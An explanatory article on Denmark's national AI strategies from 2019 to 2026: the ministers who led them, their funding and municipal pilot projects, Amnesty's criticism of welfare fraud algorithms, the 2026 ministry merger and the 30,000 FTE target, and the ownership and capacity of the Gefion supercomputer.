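# Denmark's national AI strategies and the ministers who led them

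## What did Denmark's 2019 AI strategy promise, and what came of it?

The government of Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen published Denmark's first national artificial intelligence (AI) strategy on 14 March 2019. Several ministries shared responsibility for AI at the time. A new ministry for digital affairs took over much of it in December 2022 and published a second AI document, the Strategic Approach, in December 2024. That ministry became part of the ministry for research and education in June 2026. Denmark's emphasis on ethics and its practice of testing AI in municipalities and hospitals both date from the 2019 strategy.

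### Government and digital services in Denmark

For more than a century, no party has held a majority in the Danish parliament, the Folketing, so parties govern in coalitions or as minorities. When they take office, they agree on a written programme called the government platform. They then seek votes from other parties to pass laws and the annual budget, the Finance Act. The prime minister decides which ministries exist and what each one covers, without a vote in the Folketing, so a policy area can move between ministries several times in a decade. Løkke Rasmussen led a minority coalition of three centre-right parties.

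The ministries run few of the public services that most Danes use. Five regions run the hospitals, while 98 municipalities handle elderly care, job centres, schools and building permits. A national plan for AI in welfare services depends on the spending agreements that the government negotiates each year with their associations, Danish Regions and Local Government Denmark (KL).

Danish authorities had moved much of their contact with citizens online well before 2019. Residents used a common electronic ID, NemID, and received official letters in a digital mailbox. In 2019, the Ministry of Finance and the Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs published the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. It called Denmark the most digitised country in Europe and cited a 2017 survey in which 83 per cent of Danes trusted public authorities with their personal information. The government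 wanted to raise that share to 90 per cent before 2024.

No minister was responsible for AI specifically. Rasmus Jarlov, the minister for industry, business and financial affairs, dealt with companies and investment. Sophie Løhde, the minister for public sector innovation, worked within the Ministry of Finance, as did the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), which carries out digital policy. Tommy Ahlers was minister for higher education and science, and Ellen Trane Nørby was minister of health.

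Jarlov, Løhde and Trane Nørby presented the strategy together at a national Digital Summit, according to the programme, the Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' *Digitalt Topmøde 2019* (2019). Ahlers led a separate session on ethics in education and research. Kristian Jensen headed the Ministry of Finance, one of the two ministries that published the strategy, but Løhde spoke for it publicly on the subject. Neither the programme nor the launch press release, the Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' *Denmark should be a frontrunner in responsible development and use* (2019), names Jensen.

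In the press release, Jarlov said the strategy could benefit "companies in particular, but also citizens and the public sector". Løhde spoke of relieving caseworkers of routine tasks and helping doctors make more accurate diagnoses. Trane Nørby expected AI in medical imaging to free up time for patient care. Ahlers, the most guarded of the four, warned of "hazardous elements" in the technology and wanted Danish scientists at the forefront of its development.

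### Diagnosis, objectives and principles

The strategy's starting point was that Denmark had a digital public sector but made little use of AI. Only 5 per cent of companies with more than ten employees used AI, measured as machine learning, compared with one in five of those with 250 or more. A survey of municipalities found 3 per cent using AI to improve services, although 55 per cent expected to have it in some areas within three years. Private investment in AI was lower than in Finland and Sweden, and 60 per cent of the firms that had tried to hire IT specialists reported difficulty. Developers also had little commercial reason to build speech and text systems for Danish because so few people speak it.

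The government set four objectives. Denmark should have a common ethical and human-centred basis for AI, Danish researchers should study and develop AI, Danish businesses should grow by developing and using it, and the public sector should use it to offer "world-class services". The ministries chose healthcare, energy and utilities, agriculture and transport as priority sectors, saying that businesses and authorities in those sectors already had good data.

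Six ethical principles were to guide authorities, companies and research institutions alike:

- Self-determination: people should be able to make informed and independent decisions, and AI should not take that ability away.
- Dignity: AI should not cause injury, infringe fundamental rights or undermine due process and democracy.
- Responsibility: everyone from developer to user should answer for the consequences, and it should be possible to hold a human being responsible for a decision that AI supports.
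- Explainability: those who use AI should be able to trace and explain its decisions, though not necessarily to open the algorithm to full view.
- Equality and justice: AI should not reproduce prejudices that marginalise groups, and designers should work actively against bias.
- Development: technical and organisational solutions should aim at the greatest possible progress for society, including better public services and business growth.

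The principles drew on the work of a Danish expert group on data ethics and on draft EU guidelines. They created no new legal duties, so the binding rules were still administrative law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The strategy also promised a cross-ministry working group to examine whether existing law was adequate for AI.

*Politisk bullshit-bingo om kunstig intelligens* ("Political bullshit bingo about artificial intelligence"), a column in the local-government newspaper Kommunen, attacked this part of the plan. It counted the letters "etisk" (ethical) 49 times in about 60 pages, but found surprisingly few mentions of citizens' legal protection. The columnist also objected that commercial interests could limit transparency, and saw the influence of the consultancy McKinsey, whose analysis the ministries had used for their estimates of growth and investment. The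 strategy partly answers the objection about transparency. It accepts that companies may need to protect trade secrets, but gives public authorities "a special responsibility to ensure openness and transparency". The complaint about legal protection was harder to answer, because the strategy left the legal questions to the future working group.

### New money and old money

The strategy contained 24 initiatives, ranging from a free, shared collection of Danish text, speech and dictionaries for developers to a pilot project on crop irrigation. The government also promised to open five public datasets without personal data and to evaluate the strategy every year.

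The Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' fact sheet, *Danish National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, separately lists three sums that are easy to add together by mistake.

| Amount | Period | Standing in March 2019 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKK 60 million | 2019–2027 | New money | The strategy's own initiatives |
| DKK 295 million | 2019 | Already in the Finance Act | Research into new and digital technologies |
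| DKK 200 million | Up to 2022 | A proposal that needed agreement with municipalities and regions | Trials of new technology in local services |

The new money came to less than DKK 7 million a year, or an average of DKK 2.5 million per initiative. Research funding was larger but also covered fields other than AI. Innovation Fund Denmark received DKK 215 million, including DKK 100 million for a national centre for digital research, and Independent Research Fund Denmark received DKK 80 million. The ministries also proposed a four-year investment pool of DKK 20 million for companies, which private investors were to match.

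Press coverage could make the funding look more generous. Computer Weekly's *Danish government injects €200m into AI R&D* reported more than €200 million for digital and AI research and pilot projects, but the schemes it names add up to well under half of that, and several were general digital programmes. The same article called the AI and digital share of the public research budget "relatively modest", while noting that it had grown fourfold since 2010. The IT University of Copenhagen welcomed the strategy as ambitious, but headlined its response *Førerposition inden for kunstig intelligens kræver mere dansk forskning* ("A leading position in artificial intelligence requires more Danish research"). The government defended the strategy as a first step and said further initiatives would be necessary.

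### A new government after twelve weeks

Løkke Rasmussen's coalition lost the June 2019 election, twelve weeks after the launch, and every minister who had presented the strategy left office. Mette Frederiksen formed a Social Democratic minority government and appointed no successor to Løhde. The new finance minister, Nicolai Wammen, took over responsibility for digital government.

The largest public-sector item in the plan was still a proposal at that point, so the new government could have let it lapse. Its first budget proposal, the Ministry of Finance's *Velfærd først* (2019) ("Welfare first"), described the election as a chance to set a new political direction, but ministers kept to the previous government's direction on AI. They signed the annual agreements with Danish Regions and KL on 4 and 6 September 2019, and the Agency for Digital Government's *Temperaturmåling af signaturprojekterne*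 (2021) confirms that those agreements created the fund at the full DKK 200 million. One visible change was the later addition of climate projects, which fell outside the three areas the 2019 strategy had picked for public-sector trials.

Other promised projects also went ahead, including the national research centre, which opened in 2020 as the Digital Research Centre Denmark (DIREC). Its budget was DKK 275 million over five years, including DKK 100 million from Innovation Fund Denmark, according to *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares their policies. The OECD treats the 2024 Strategic Approach as a continuation of work under the 2019 strategy.

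The strategy promised a Data Ethics Council in 2019 to make recommendations, follow technological development and support public debate. The council was advisory and could not stop a project. By April 2021 it had produced a tool for judging the risks of combining data registers, which the Agency for Digital Government's *Knowledge Assessment of Projects of the Danish National Artificial Intelligence Uptake Fund* (2021) recommended to authorities working with AI.

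The strategy included plans for a data-ethics label that consumers could recognise and a requirement that the largest firms report on their data-ethics policies. The reporting requirement applied to financial years from 2021. The label launched in 2021 as the D-seal (D-mærket), a voluntary scheme that covers IT security as well as responsible use of data. Business associations and the Danish Consumer Council founded it, so the government's idea was carried out largely by private organisations.

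### The signature projects

Most of the practical experience came from the signature projects, which were publicly funded trials of AI in municipalities, regions and hospitals. The DKK 200 million fund supported 40 of them, with 15 starting in 2020, 13 in 2021 and 12 in 2022. Municipalities and regions ran 20 each. All the regional projects were in health, while the municipal ones covered social care, employment, administration and climate, and one was in health.

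Grants ranged from DKK 1.5 to 9.5 million, with most between 4 and 6 million, according to the Agency for Digital Government's *Status på signaturprojekterne 2022* (2023). The first 15 grants add up to about DKK 67 million, more than all the new money in the strategy itself. That total matches the DKK 20 million for 2019 and DKK 47 million for 2020 reported in DK Nyt's *Kommuner og regioner skal afprøve kunstig intelligens*.

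One successful trial took place in Norddjurs, a municipality in eastern Jutland. Norddjurs received large volumes of email and digital post in a common inbox, and employees had to read each item, forward it to the right colleague and file it. The project built one module to convert emails, scanned letters and other messages into a common format, a second to categorise each message by analysing its text, and a third to give managers an overview of the results. Employees learned to watch for wrongly sorted post, which helped the municipality improve the model's accuracy. Norddjurs reported that the time spent distributing post fell by about 66 per cent. Three municipalities used the system at first, and seven did by 2024.

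Seven of the AI signature projects had finished by April 2022, and only one of those had entered regular use. The fullest account is the Agency for Digital Government's *Evaluering af AI-signaturprojekter* (2024). It reports that in spring 2024, six of the 40 projects (15 per cent) had finished and were in operation, 18 (45 per cent) were still under way, and 16 (40 per cent) had ended without entering operation.

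All six systems in operation and three of the unfinished projects had produced financial gains. One of the six, from Syddjurs, became FleetOptimiser, a program that simulates past journeys to work out how many vehicles a municipality needs. Aarhus used it to find 13 surplus cars in its home-care service and estimated a saving of DKK 3 million over five years. Twelve authorities were using the program by the time of the evaluation.

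Participants reported improved skills in 82 per cent of the projects, greater efficiency in 26 per cent and better service in 21 per cent. These are their own assessments, from an evaluation made for the agency, KL and Danish Regions, which also backed the programme. The full version, also published by the Agency for Digital Government, gives a hopeful count of 22 projects either in operation or able to get there. That figure is a forecast, because most of the unfinished projects were still in development or testing. A fairer defence of the programme is that its purpose was to learn, and that some trials were bound to fail.

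Data problems were the most common difficulty, affecting 79 per cent of projects, followed by legal problems at 68 per cent. For the 16 projects that ended unused, the main reason given was the law in four cases and poor performance in four. The two causes could overlap. In one Aarhus project, officials decided for legal reasons not to combine datasets, so the model had less information than the caseworkers and was of little use to them.

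Køge, a municipality south of Copenhagen, built a tool to identify people in home care who were at risk of going to hospital within 30 days. The model predicted about half of the admissions, and about 80 per cent of its predictions were correct. But the tool amounted to profiling, which the Danish Data Protection Agency regards as especially intrusive. Under the GDPR such use needs an explicit basis in national law. Køge could not find a clear enough one, so it closed the project despite the good results.

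Other projects had a related problem because they relied on section 10 of the Danish Data Protection Act, which allows the use of personal data for research and statistics but not for running a finished system. A municipality could therefore lawfully develop a tool but not put it into operation. The six systems that did enter operation were in areas such as administration and technical services, where they handled less sensitive data and did not support decisions about citizens' rights. These uses were more modest than the strategy's examples, which included decision support for doctors and early identification of people at risk of long-term unemployment.

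Municipalities and regions told the evaluators that central guidance had not kept up with national ambitions. Each authority's lawyers often had to interpret the rules for themselves, and could reach different answers. The authorities asked for a list of "green zones", uses that are clearly lawful, and for the Folketing to update laws written without AI in mind. The evaluation also suggested binding rulings, like those that Danish taxpayers can obtain for a fee.

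By then, the Data Protection Agency had issued guidance on public authorities' use of AI, and in March 2024 it and the Agency for Digital Government announced a regulatory sandbox, in which officials advise selected projects on how to comply with the rules. Both came after the last round of signature projects had begun, and neither could provide the explicit legal basis that Køge had lacked, because that required legislation.

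## What did the digital ministry do about AI, and why was it merged?

Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen created the digital ministry in December 2022, when she formed a majority coalition with the liberal party Venstre and the centrist Moderates. The ministry took over the Agency for Digital Government from the Ministry of Finance. Over the next three and a half years, it secured money for a second AI strategy, published it, and joined municipalities and regions in a taskforce to spread AI systems across the public sector. In June 2026, Frederiksen merged the ministry into the research and education ministry. The incoming minister said the two fields overlapped, while the outgoing minister called the merger a mistake.

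### The ministers

| Minister | Party | In office | Main step on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Bjerre | Venstre | 15 December 2022 – 23 November 2023 | Proposed a national digital strategy |
| Mia Wagner | Venstre | 23 November – 7 December 2023 | None |
| Marie Bjerre | Venstre | 7 December 2023 – 29 August 2024 | Secured the February 2024 agreement |
| Caroline Stage Olsen | Moderates | 29 August 2024 – June 2026 | Published the Strategic Approach |
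| Christina Egelund | Moderates | From June 2026 | Took over digital policy in the merged ministry |

Wagner, a businesswoman, fell ill and resigned after 14 days, and Bjerre returned to the post, according to Computerworld's *Caroline Stage kritiserer ministeriesammenlægning* (2026). In August 2024 Bjerre became minister for European affairs, and the ministry gave up responsibility for gender equality and became the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Egelund, then minister for higher education and science, stood in for Stage in February 2026.

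### The February 2024 agreement

Bjerre published the government's proposal for a national digital strategy in November 2023, shortly before Wagner's brief term. On 8 February 2024 she reached an agreement on it with every party in the Folketing. It had 29 initiatives and a budget of DKK 740 million, including DKK 61 million (about 8 per cent) for a new AI strategy. The regulatory sandbox for AI projects was part of the digital strategy and cost DKK 17 million.

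The coalition had the majority to act alone, but an agreement across the whole parliament is more likely to survive a change of government. The coalition that took office in 2026 promised to respect existing agreements. Bjerre therefore left her successor the money and broad support for an AI strategy, but not the strategy itself.

### The Strategic Approach

Stage and the finance minister, Nicolai Wammen, launched the Strategic Approach on 2 December 2024. It was much narrower than the 2019 strategy, with four initiatives instead of 24. Three principles were to guide the development and use of AI:

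- AI should respect fundamental rights and Danish values.
- Danish companies should be able to compete globally.
- Denmark should aim to lead the world in using AI in the public sector.

The OECD lists a basic grant for each initiative and further sums from other political agreements.

| Initiative | Basic grant, 2024–2027 (DKK million) | Additional money (DKK million) |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Taskforce for AI | 30.6 | – |
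| Research centre for AI in society | 20.7 | 30 |
| Platform for Danish language models | 20.7 | 10 |
| Open Danish text data | 21.1 | 10 |
| Sum | 93.1 | 50 |

The OECD gives a total of DKK 133.1 million for all four initiatives, although its summary mentions the figure directly after the taskforce, so readers could take it as the taskforce's funding alone. The individual amounts add up to DKK 143.1 million, so the official total seems to leave out one of the two DKK 10 million additions. Without the taskforce, the basic grants come to DKK 62.5 million, close to the sum in Bjerre's agreement.

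The Strategic Approach had about half the budget of the 2019 strategy, based on the OECD's figure of DKK 260 million for the earlier strategy from 2019 to 2022. That figure matches the 2019 strategy's own new funding plus the fund for the signature projects.

The taskforce was the most direct response to the signature projects. The state, KL and Danish Regions set it up to identify what was holding authorities back and to introduce AI systems on a large scale, rather than fund more small local experiments. By June 2026 it had large-scale projects under way, and the new government promised to continue them.

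The research centre, CAISA, studies how society uses AI and advises authorities and companies. It was also meant to evaluate and monitor generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Denmark had lacked similar monitoring after 2019, when no central body tracked progress on the strategy as a whole, according to the OECD. CAISA is much smaller than its partner in more technical research, the Pioneer Centre for Artificial Intelligence, which has about DKK 352 million for 2021 to 2034. By November 2026, CAISA's researchers were taking part in the public debate on AI and jobs.

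The two remaining initiatives addressed the shortage of good AI systems for Danish, which the 2019 strategy had also tried to fix. One involved Danish Foundation Models, a collaboration between three universities and the Alexandra Institute, a non-profit technology institute. It was to run a secure platform where companies and authorities could use and adapt Danish language models. The other initiative, on Danish text, was to start with material from the National Archives, the Royal Danish Library and the Folketing, and to explore whether the state could acquire copyrighted works for free use. In its 2025 account, the OECD still described both initiatives as future work.

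### Amnesty's criticism of welfare algorithms

A few weeks before the launch, Amnesty International published *Coded Injustice* (2024), a report on algorithms at Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays state pensions, housing support and child benefits. Udbetaling Danmark combined data from public registers and used up to 60 models to select recipients for fraud checks. One model identified people who claimed benefits as single but might be living with a partner. Another factored in ties to countries outside the European Economic Area.

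Amnesty argued that these criteria made migrants, people with disabilities and people in unusual living arrangements more likely to be investigated. It also thought the system probably fell under the EU AI Act's ban on "social scoring". Udbetaling Danmark replied that it had a legal basis for collecting and combining the data, and rejected the comparison with social scoring. The authorities also stressed that the models only select cases, while caseworkers make the decisions.

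That reply does not fully answer the objection, because an investigation can be a burden even when the caseworker finds nothing wrong. But Amnesty could not measure how often the models wrongly selected people from particular groups. The authorities gave it redacted documents and declined a joint audit, so its argument rested mainly on the design of the models and on interviews. That evidence is enough to identify a risk of discrimination but not to establish how large it is.

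The fraud models were older than the Strategic Approach and not part of it, but they showed how its first and third principles could conflict. Municipalities had asked for clearer laws, and Køge had lacked a legal basis for its health tool. Udbetaling Danmark had a legal basis for its fraud models, but Amnesty objected that the law allowed too much. Legislation that solved Køge's problem could therefore make Amnesty's concern more pressing.

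### The merger in June 2026

After the March 2026 election, Frederiksen formed a new coalition with the Socialist People's Party, the Moderates and the Social Liberals (Radikale Venstre). Egelund became minister for research, education and digitalisation. Stage won re-election to the Folketing but did not become a minister.

Stage criticised the merger at the handover ceremony. "Digitalisation is not a niche area," she said, arguing that an independent ministry should not become a hyphen in a larger one. Egelund told the broadcaster TV 2 that she disagreed. She saw political and professional overlap between the two fields, and said AI sat where research and digital policy meet and was already part of students' daily lives, Computerworld reported.

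The two ministers belonged to the same party, and both had a stake in the outcome, since Stage was losing her post and Egelund was gaining a larger one. Egelund explained why AI fits with universities and research, but her argument is weaker for the rest of the portfolio, such as electronic ID and digital mail, which have little to do with either. She did not say that the old ministry had failed. The same coalition gave AI more space in its programme than any government before it, so the merger did not mean that the government had lost interest in the subject.

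### AI in the 2026 government platform

The four parties' government platform (Regeringen, 2026) was the first in Denmark with a separate chapter on AI, according to Kasper Lynge Jacobsen, chief AI analyst at the business association Dansk Erhverv, in Computerworld's *Regeringsgrundlaget er ambitiøst på AI* (2026). The parties planned digital assistants across the welfare services, an AI "driving licence" for the public and a national strategy for AI in schools and higher education. They also intended to discuss a fund to help people retrain when AI changes the skills their jobs require.

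The government planned an acceleration fund as its main tool for the public sector. The fund would pay for and support the introduction of selected AI systems with high potential, and companies and employees would take part. The AI chapter included neither a budget for the fund nor an explanation of how officials would choose the systems.

Jacobsen welcomed the chapter but found several of the proposals "too soft". He wanted the fund to reward authorities for fewer errors, faster decisions or better service, rather than just for buying a new model. A caseworker may save half an hour a day, he argued, but the real value comes only when citizens get quicker and better answers. He also wanted managers, not IT departments, to be responsible for the projects. Jacobsen represents companies that sell such systems, which may explain why he saw close cooperation with business as the fastest route.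 However, his argument for measuring results does not depend on who supplies the technology.

The second important proposal was a general legal basis under data protection law for authorities' use of AI. Legal problems had held back many of the signature projects. A general rule could help with routine tasks such as sorting post or summarising documents, but it may do less for profiling tools like Køge's, which need a more explicit basis. The effect will depend on how precisely the Folketing defines the permitted uses and their safeguards.

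### The productivity estimate

The government also gave an estimate of what AI might be worth. If productivity grew by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more each year than expected, it wrote, prosperity could be DKK 30 to 60 billion higher over ten years. The calculation works if the Danish economy produces about DKK 3,000 billion a year, which is roughly its actual size:

- An extra 0.1 per cent a year for ten years gives 1.001¹⁰ ≈ 1.010, so the economy ends up about 1 per cent larger. One per cent of DKK 3,000 billion is DKK 30 billion.
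- An extra 0.2 per cent a year gives 1.002¹⁰ ≈ 1.020, or about 2 per cent. This is DKK 60 billion.

The amounts are therefore the additional output in the tenth year alone, compared with what the economy would otherwise have produced. At the lower rate, the gain would be about DKK 3 billion in the first year, 6 billion in the second and so on, for a total of around DKK 165 billion over the decade.

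Jacobsen called the estimate fair and sober. It is modest, but the government only calculated what a given increase in productivity would be worth, and did not show that AI would cause that increase.

### The target of 30,000 full-time equivalents

The government expected a "massive" investment in AI to free at least 30,000 full-time equivalents in the public sector, meaning the work that 30,000 full-time employees do in a year. This is the AI chapter's best-known number. The chapter set no deadline, but the public debate has treated 2035 as the target year.

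The idea of using technology to free up labour was older than the government. In a joint digital strategy for 2022 to 2025, the state, municipalities and regions had agreed on a ten-year plan for automation because they expected a staff shortage in welfare services. The target also came before the platform, since Jacobsen described it as an ambition that had been public earlier. It rests on calculations that divide jobs into tasks and estimate the time AI could save on each, according to Børsen's *Regeringens mål for kunstig intelligens udfordrer velfærden* (2026). By these calculations, the country could manage with 9,000 fewer public school teachers, almost a third of the target.

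Denmark has roughly 750,000 full-time equivalents in public employment, so the target amounts to about 4 per cent of them, or a little under half a per cent a year over the nine years to 2035. It is also around 1 per cent of all employment in Denmark. If the people affected produced as much in other jobs, the gain would be close to the lower end of the government's productivity estimate, although the AI chapter does not connect the two figures.

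Task-based estimates can easily seem more certain than they are. In *Vi ved ikke, hvor mange job AI vil koste*, Morsing (2026) reported CAISA researchers' warning that people often read such figures as predictions of job losses, even though a job does not necessarily disappear because AI can do one of its tasks. Estimates of savings have the same problem. Saving ten minutes for each of 50 employees adds up to more than a full working day, but an employer cannot remove a position unless it can reorganise the work.

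### The dispute in autumn 2026

Carl-Johan Dalgaard, an economics professor and former chair of the Danish Economic Councils, criticised the target in Børsen on 6 October. His main objection was that the government could not have both fewer employees and better service. He argued that it had to choose between more room in public budgets and the relative quality of public services.

Anders Borup Christensen, chief economist of the employers' organisation Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening, summarised and replied to that argument five days later in Børsen's *Regeringens AI-mål for den offentlige sektor er fornuftigt og fremsynet* (2026). He called the target sensible and far-sighted, and argued that the public sector should free up workers for private companies, particularly after a sharp rise in the number of administrative staff in central government.

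The platform's wording allows both interpretations. The government promised "better and faster service" and wrote that the purpose was to free time for other tasks, which suggests that employees would stay in the public sector. Christensen wanted at least some of them to leave it. Dalgaard's point is strongest here, because an authority can use a saved hour to improve its service or to reduce its staff, but not both. If AI saves enough time, an authority could maintain its current standard of service with fewer people, but it would give up the improvement it could have made with the saved time.

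Others doubted that the hours would be saved at all. Netcompany, a Danish IT company and large supplier to the public sector, had estimated that AI could save up to 90,000 full-time equivalents, three times the government's figure. Brit Ross Winthereik and Helene Ratner, both professors at the Technical University of Denmark, responded in Børsen's *Den manglende økonomi i velfærdsstatens påståede AI-revolution* (2026) that the estimate used uncertain assumptions, omitted significant costs and understated how hard it is to turn working hours into savings. The last point applies equally to the government's lower target.

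### The 2027 research and budget agreements

The finance minister, Peter Hummelgaard, presented the government's budget proposal for 2027 on 9 October. *Få overblikket* (Fyhn, 2026) listed a new AI fund among the proposal's main points, alongside tax cuts, defence and schools. The planned acceleration fund had thus moved from the government platform into the budget negotiations within four months.

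On 17 November, Egelund presented an agreement with a broad majority in the Folketing on DKK 2.1 billion for research and innovation in 2027. The press release, Forsknings-, Uddannelses- og Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Bredt politisk flertal indgår aftale om fordelingen af 2,1 mia. kr* (2026), featured AI prominently and described it as a way to make Denmark more independent. B.T.'s *Folketinget giver milliarder til forskning i grøn omstilling og forsvar* (2026) instead led with the green transition and defence. The DKK 2.1 billion covers all these fields as well as health and welfare research, so it should not count as an AI budget. The agreement illustrates Egelund's case for the merger, because one minister could now both negotiate research funding and set digital policy.

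The government reached its budget agreement with two left-wing parties, Enhedslisten and Alternativet, on 29 November. In Finansministeriet's *Aftale om finansloven for 2027* (2026), ministers emphasised pensions, schools, dental care and the environment. But the agreement combined a faster spread of AI in the public sector with cuts of several hundred million kroner to central government administration, according to Computerworld's *Regeringen vil spare flere hundrede millioner kroner med AI* (2026).

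DM, a trade union for university graduates, feared that politicians would collect the financial gains from AI before anyone had achieved them. Some of its members' jobs are at risk, but Computerworld's column *Vi måler AI i sparede årsværk* (2026) gave a similar warning the same week, drawing on earlier digital reforms. If an authority's budget is cut first and the AI system arrives late or works poorly, fewer employees have to do the same work.

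Region Østdanmark, the new health region for eastern Denmark, had already faced similar criticism over its plan to free DKK 180 million with AI and other digital technology. In September 2026, Computerworld's *Region skal frigøre 180 millioner kroner med AI og digital teknologi* (2026) reported that the region could not explain how it would do so.

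## Who paid for the Gefion supercomputer, and who uses it?

Gefion, Denmark's first supercomputer for AI, started up in Copenhagen on 23 October 2024. The Novo Nordisk Foundation committed about DKK 600 million to it, and the Export and Investment Fund of Denmark (EIFO), a state fund, contributed DKK 100 million. Their combined funding was about five times the total budget for the four initiatives in the Strategic Approach, which the government published six weeks later. They set up a company, the Danish Centre for AI Innovation (DCAI), to own and run the machine. In November 2026 Netcompany, the IT company behind the estimate of 90,000 full-time equivalents, agreed to buy almost a quarter of DCAI.

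### Why Denmark wanted its own AI computer

Developers train and run AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. An AI supercomputer connects hundreds or thousands of GPUs so they can work together on one problem. A country can also rent GPUs from a cloud company, usually an American one. This is easier for many users because the cloud company replaces old chips and pays for idle ones.

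The main arguments for building a supercomputer in Denmark were access to computing power and control over data. According to DCAI's launch announcement, *Denmark’s first AI supercomputer is now operational*, Denmark had no supercomputer with GPUs, and consultations across the country had identified computing power as a key obstacle for AI researchers. Danish researchers could already apply for time on LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland that Denmark helps to fund, but they lacked capacity at home.

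Control over data matters most to hospitals, authorities and drug companies, which may not want, or be allowed, to process their records on foreign systems. "Danish data sovereignty" was already one of the aims when the French company Eviden won the contract to build Gefion, according to Digitalisation World's *The Novo Nordisk Foundation chooses Eviden to build “Gefion” in Denmark*. Morten Bødskov, then business minister, put more weight on the competitiveness of Danish companies.

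### The owners and their payments

The Novo Nordisk Foundation is a charitable foundation and the largest shareholder in the drug company Novo Nordisk. Its wealth grew with sales of the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, as GZERO Media's *How Ozempic is funding an AI supercomputer* explained. The American chip maker Nvidia is a partner in the project but owns no part of DCAI. It provides hardware, software, training and expertise, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Danish Centre for AI Innovation*.

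The foundation held the large majority of DCAI until 10 November 2026, when the owners announced a new investment round of about DKK 500 million. Elkjær reported in *Netcompany skyder 325 mio. kr. i dansk supercomputer* (2026) that Netcompany is paying DKK 325 million for new shares. EconoTimes' *Netcompany Agrees to Invest DKK 325 Million in Gefion Operator* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms.

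| Owner | Paid in 2024 (DKK million) | Share in 2024 | New money, November 2026 (DKK million) | Share after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | about 600 | 85% | Undisclosed | 52.6% |
| EIFO | 100 | 15% | 150 | 23.7% |
| Netcompany | – | – | 325 | 23.7% |

The price values DCAI at DKK 875 million before the new money, a quarter more than the two founders first put in. The other terms make it possible to estimate the undisclosed amount, if all three owners paid the same price per share:

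- Netcompany's DKK 325 million buys 23.7 per cent, so the whole company is worth about DKK 1,371 million after the deal.
- EIFO's equal share is also worth DKK 325 million. Only 150 million of that is new, so its old shares were worth DKK 175 million, or 20 per cent of 875 million.
- The foundation's 52.6 per cent is worth about DKK 721 million. Its old 80 per cent was worth 700 million, which leaves roughly DKK 20 million in new money.

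On these figures, EIFO's share had already risen from 15 to about 20 per cent before the round, and the foundation paid very little of the new investment.

Danish company law requires a two-thirds majority to amend a company's articles of association. Before the deal, the foundation held that majority alone. It can still win ordinary votes, but it now needs the support of either EIFO or Netcompany to amend the articles, unless the owners have agreed otherwise among themselves.

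EIFO answers to the business minister, so the digital ministry was never responsible for the state's stake. Bødskov was business minister when Gefion opened, and Martin Lidegaard, as minister for business and competitiveness, held the post in November 2026. Egelund appeared with Lidegaard when the owners presented the new investment.

DCAI's first chief executive was Nadia Carlsten, a specialist in AI and quantum technology. The owners announced her appointment in EIFO's *CEO appointed to lead Denmark’s AI supercomputer initiative* (2024). By August 2026 a later chief executive was also leaving, for a new job in European AI, according to a headline on Computerworld's topic page *Supercomputer*. Nana Bule chairs the board. Netcompany may nominate one of the board's four directors and has chosen its own chief executive, André Rogaczewski.

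### How powerful Gefion is

Gefion opened with 1,528 Nvidia H100 chips. Soon after, it was 21st on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of equations. TOP500's *Gefion* lists its speed on this test as 66.59 petaflops, or about 67 million billion calculations per second.

Newer machines have since overtaken Gefion. In June 2026 TOP500 ranked the Swedish supercomputer Arrhenius 42nd, with 66.82 petaflops, and Gefion's slightly lower result would put it at about 43rd. Arrhenius achieved about the same performance with 38 per cent less power, using 1,088 kilowatts in the test to Gefion's 1,753. A country that owns a supercomputer has to pay to replace it if it wants to keep up.

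The TOP500 test is a poor measure of AI performance, however, because it requires very precise numbers, while AI models can use much less precise ones. Digitalisation World reported that Gefion can in theory reach 6 exaflops at low precision, about 90 times its TOP500 result.

Gefion's first major expansion came in August 2026, when DCAI presented 16 new servers with eight Nvidia B300 chips each, 128 in total. The servers are meant for generative AI and large open models, which users can download and run themselves. Computerworld's *Den danske supercomputer Gefion genopstår i ny version* (2026) wrote that the new chips would bring Gefion's total capacity level with that of several of the large American AI companies. That cannot be right, since the largest of those companies have hundreds of thousands of such chips.

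In October DCAI was preparing to spend another quarter of a billion kroner on hardware, according to Computerworld's *Investerer kvart milliard kroner i dansk supercomputer* (2026). That is more than a third of what the founders first paid for the project. The owners expect demand to shift from training models to running them for large numbers of users, so the expansion favours chips for generative AI.

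### How users get access

Gefion's users are DCAI's customers, whether they come from a university, a company or a public authority. The launch announcement included neither prices nor a reserved share of computing time for public research, although the state was a co-owner. Netcompany, the new co-owner, is a listed company that has to justify the investment to its shareholders, so it may press for higher earnings or may benefit mainly by selling its own services on the machine.

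The first users got in through a competition. DCAI received more than 50 proposals in three weeks and chose six for a pilot phase:

- The Danish Meteorological Institute proposed a weather forecasting system based on AI. Such systems learn from past weather, which takes a lot of computing power, but can then produce forecasts quickly.
- One group at the University of Copenhagen wanted to simulate quantum algorithms that calculate how molecules recognise each other, a question that matters in drug discovery.
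- Another group at the university planned a general AI model of genetic data.
- The Technical University of Denmark planned to study how an enzyme converts carbon dioxide.
- Teton, a healthcare start-up, worked with the University of Copenhagen on an AI assistant for care staff that learns from video.
- Go Autonomous, another start-up, wanted to automate data entry from business documents.

The quantum project shows why some researchers need so many chips at once. An ordinary computer that fully simulates a quantum computer with *n* qubits has to store 2ⁿ numbers, so each extra qubit doubles the memory required. At 16 bytes per number, 42 qubits take about 70 terabytes and 43 take about 141. Gefion's original chips have 80 gigabytes each, or roughly 122 terabytes in total, so the whole machine could fully simulate at most 42 qubits.

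DCAI's descriptions of the six projects cover the researchers' aims but not their findings. There is more evidence of demand for Gefion than of scientific results from it. In June 2025 Novo Nordisk signed a multi-year agreement to use the machine for drug discovery, as AIwire (2025) reported. The foundation is therefore both the majority owner of DCAI and the largest shareholder in one of its main customers. This is a good reason to publish the rules for access, especially when computing time is scarce, though it does not prove that Novo Nordisk gets better terms than others.

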